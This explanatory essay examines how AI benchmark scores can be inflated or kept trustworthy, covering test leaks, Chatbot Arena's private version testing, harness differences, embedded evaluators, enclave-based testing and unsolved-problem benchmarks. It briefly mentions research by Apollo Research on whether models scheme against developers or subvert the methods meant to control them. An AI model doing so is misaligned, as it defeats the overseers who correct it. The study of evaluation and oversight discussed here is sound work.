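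No such leak has been documented, but one would not be easy to detect. One check is to ask a model to continue the text of a test, but this works best on base models, and companies with closed models mostly sell access only to tuned ones. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a stand-in model on some benchmark questions and not on others, then taught a classifier to recognise how its answers differed between the two groups. They tested the classifier on StarCoder-7B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, using 108 programming problems already known to be in its training data. The classifier found more than 65% of them, so it missed up to about a third. It also needs the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, which only some APIs provide.

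High scores on semi-private questions do not show a leak either. In December 2026 an entry in ARC Prize's competition scored 91.25% on the fully private version of its second benchmark (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). That is close to what the best closed models score on the semi-private set, and the organisers did not have to send the fully private puzzles to any developer because the winning programs can run offline.

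A tester could check for a leak more directly by randomly splitting a new set of questions in half, sending a developer only one half, and testing the developer's next model on both halves a year later. If the model did clearly better on the half the developer had already received, a leak would be the most likely explanation. The number of questions is again a problem. For a model that solves about 80% of them, each half would need roughly 500 questions to distinguish a five-point difference from chance, and ARC Prize's semi-private sets for its first two benchmarks have only 100 and 120.

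## Who controls the test, and which designs need less trust?

A company can raise its score without seeing the questions in advance by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. It will tend to look better than an equally good rival that entered only one.

The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, where each user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

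In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models from 42 developers using records of about two million of these contests. They collected contests from the site in early 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them, to find versions that companies were testing privately. The answers linked 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. These counts are estimates because models can be wrong about who made them.

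Meta did not have to publish the scores of all 27 versions. The Llama 4 version that ranked highly was not the one Meta released, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recounts in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said in a statement Willison reproduced that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized that version to appeal to voters.

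LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the audit's charges. The company is now named Arena, and the table's last column gives its current policy, taken from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| A few favoured companies could test many private versions | Any company could, if there was capacity; Cohere had tested nine that year, more than OpenAI or xAI | Still allowed, with no fixed limit |
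| Companies could hide poor scores | Its policy was always to publish results only for publicly available models | Private scores go only to the developer; a public model's test cannot be stopped |
| OpenAI and Google received about 40% of the data, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9% | Open models had 40.9%, counting those that publish only their weights | Public models usually have an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments |
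| The site had quietly retired 205 models and listed only 47 | It would mark retired models clearly | A public list of retired models |
| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test | ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts that an AI model marks, so it does not represent Arena | Developers still receive conversations from their private tests |

The two sides' figures for open models hardly conflict. Singh and colleagues attribute a further 29.7% of the data to models with only their weights published, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%. OpenAI and Google still have about two-fifths of the data between them.

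ArenaHard is a different test from Arena, as LMArena says, but models' scores on the two are closely correlated. The model in the experiment improved on ArenaHard but slipped slightly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.5% to 65.9%. This suggests that it adapted to the kind of prompt used in Arena. Old prompts may also help directly, because 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

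### Picking the best of 27

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. Some versions will score too high by luck and others too low. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 will on average exceed the true score by

10 × ∫ x · 27 φ(x) Φ(x)²⁶ dx ≈ 10 × 2.0 = 20 points,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below x. On Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of contests, but many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped. They did, and that is why the chance to pick the higher score is valuable.

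The two sides disagreed about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports inconsistent gains from its simulation: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical reply, objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 scores should be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so 11 points would fit a standard error of about five. This estimate is compatible with the 20 points above because more votes make each score more precise, so picking the highest one gains less from luck.

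Votes cast after release also help correct the winning model's score. If the model gets as many new votes as it had before release, and the site pools them, the expected excess falls from 20 points to 10. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which largely addresses the part of the excess that comes from luck.

Collecting fresh votes does not deal with real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want, but Willison notes that they tend to favor bulleted lists and answers of a certain length. A company with 27 tries can find the version that suits those tastes, and fresh votes from the same kind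 of people will favor that version again.

Willison wanted the leaderboard to state how many versions each company had tried and how the other versions scored. Singh and colleagues went further and asked LMArena to publish every private score permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. They also asked it to retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose matchups that reduce uncertainty, and list every model it removes. LMArena adopted the list of removed models, but did not cap private versions or publish their scores.

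Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena earns money by evaluating models for AI companies, according to its press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can affect scores more than any of this. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra's best score was 99.9% with the other harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other.

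A leak cannot explain this gap, since the tasks were the same. The standard harness score allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other score comes closer to showing what the model can do with its maker's tools. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score from the standard harness would be badly misleading, so ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them clearly. The higher score requires more trust in OpenAI, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one request to the next.

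### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Outsiders who test a model before its release depend on the developer for time, access and often permission to publish. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 than it had for o1. METR thought more work would have produced higher scores. A rushed test therefore tends to understate what a model can do, which is more dangerous than overstating it if the purpose is to find risks.

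OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. In a response published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. This addresses a complaint about which models the assessors saw, but not the complaint about testing time.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, objected in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) to giving outside testers access to models late. Until recently, it wrote, outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. A test of the model alone also gives little information about how well the company monitors it.

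Some of the information developers withhold could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic therefore shows more to a few evaluators, who then publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving staff from METR access similar to an employee's. The team of six has company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026) of the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

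METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from November, shows how much a company can still remove. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one Syzov describes. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

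OpenAI followed with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI with limited access (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's six-week pilot reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

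OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the work and the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise.

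Evaluators inside a company could determine things that no outside test can, such as whether benchmark problems are in the training data, or how many versions the company tried before it announced a score. So far they have focused on other questions. Apollo Research will study whether models subvert the methods meant to align and control them, and contamination is not among its four topics. Placing evaluators inside a company for months is also expensive, and the public has to trust their conclusions without necessarily ever seeing the evidence.

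### Testing inside a secure enclave

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure for their double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, published in November 2026, roughly as follows.

1. The developer and the tester agree to run the test, and one of them starts the enclave. Starting it brings only one special power, the ability to switch it off.
2. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, using a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects before sending anything. This check is called attestation.
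3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The tester uploads the questions and the code for the evaluation. Both use encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should receive them, and shuts down.

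The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and later decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

The pilot did not fully meet the standard in step 4. Gemini relied on some proprietary Google code that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI accepted it without being able to inspect all of it. Uninspected code could in principle copy the prompts out of the enclave. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check that it matched its published source.

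In theory, the tester needs to trust only that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud provider will not collude. In this test, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Accidental leakage through ordinary logs became much less likely, but AVERI still had to trust Google considerably more than the design should require. An independent cloud provider and verifier would remove part of that problem.

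The method adds less than 5% in computing overhead. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The method also has to work for larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, while the biggest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many processors. The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial, which tested the old and tiny GPT-2 on five rows of data.

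An enclave protects the questions, but a developer could still inflate its score by training on look-alike questions or submitting 27 versions of a model. The enclave also doesn't prove, on its own, that the model inside is the one customers use. The developer would also have to publish a fingerprint of the weights and show that its commercial service runs the same ones.

### Exams that become public, and problems nobody has solved

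Cruz and Aji's proposed sealed exam deals with repeated attempts more directly, because each developer would commit to one entry before anyone outside the organising committee sees the problems. The organisers would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted problem set in advance, so outsiders could later check that nobody had changed it. People who wrote problems could not enter models. If the organisers found a scoring error, they would announce it and rerun every entry. Publishing the problems afterwards would help outsiders find mistakes like those that went unnoticed for so long in FrontierMath.

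Models can score much lower on fresh questions. Cruz and Aji cite a new set of school mathematics problems, written to resemble the public GSM8k, on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%. But each exam works only once, because a model released a month later would face questions that were already public. Organisers would therefore need a constant supply of good new problems. They would also have to trust a closed model's developer not to change the model behind its API during the exam. An enclave could help with that if the developer committed to a fingerprint of the weights beforehand.

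Epoch AI avoids the need for secret answers in its FrontierMath Open Problems by using problems that nobody has solved. The problems require mathematical objects or methods that a computer program, called a verifier, can check without a known solution. Epoch AI retires each problem once an AI system solves it, according to its *About FrontierMath*. OpenAI is the only company to have bought the verifiers, which contain no answers but let it check as many attempts as it likes on its own.

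These problems are an imperfect measure of ability. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of them cannot be solved, and it gives no percentage scores. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers could not reliably recognise a correct solution. Credit can also be hard to assign. In August Epoch AI credited one solution to humans after an author said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. A month later it added a label for joint work.

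FrontierMath Erdős is closer to an ordinary benchmark. It has 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Epoch AI gives every model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. No model could have memorised a solution that did not exist when its training ended. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can exclude any problem solved before a newer model's training ended.

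The drawback is that the test hardly separates the models, since four of the five tied at zero. It also measures skill at writing Lean, which can be a huge task in itself. An earlier AI solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

Extra attempts also led to more solved problems here. With larger budgets and varied setups, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, and the total cost rose from about $20,000 for the official run to more than $220,000. Epoch AI published how many attempts each solution took and left Astra's official score at 3%.
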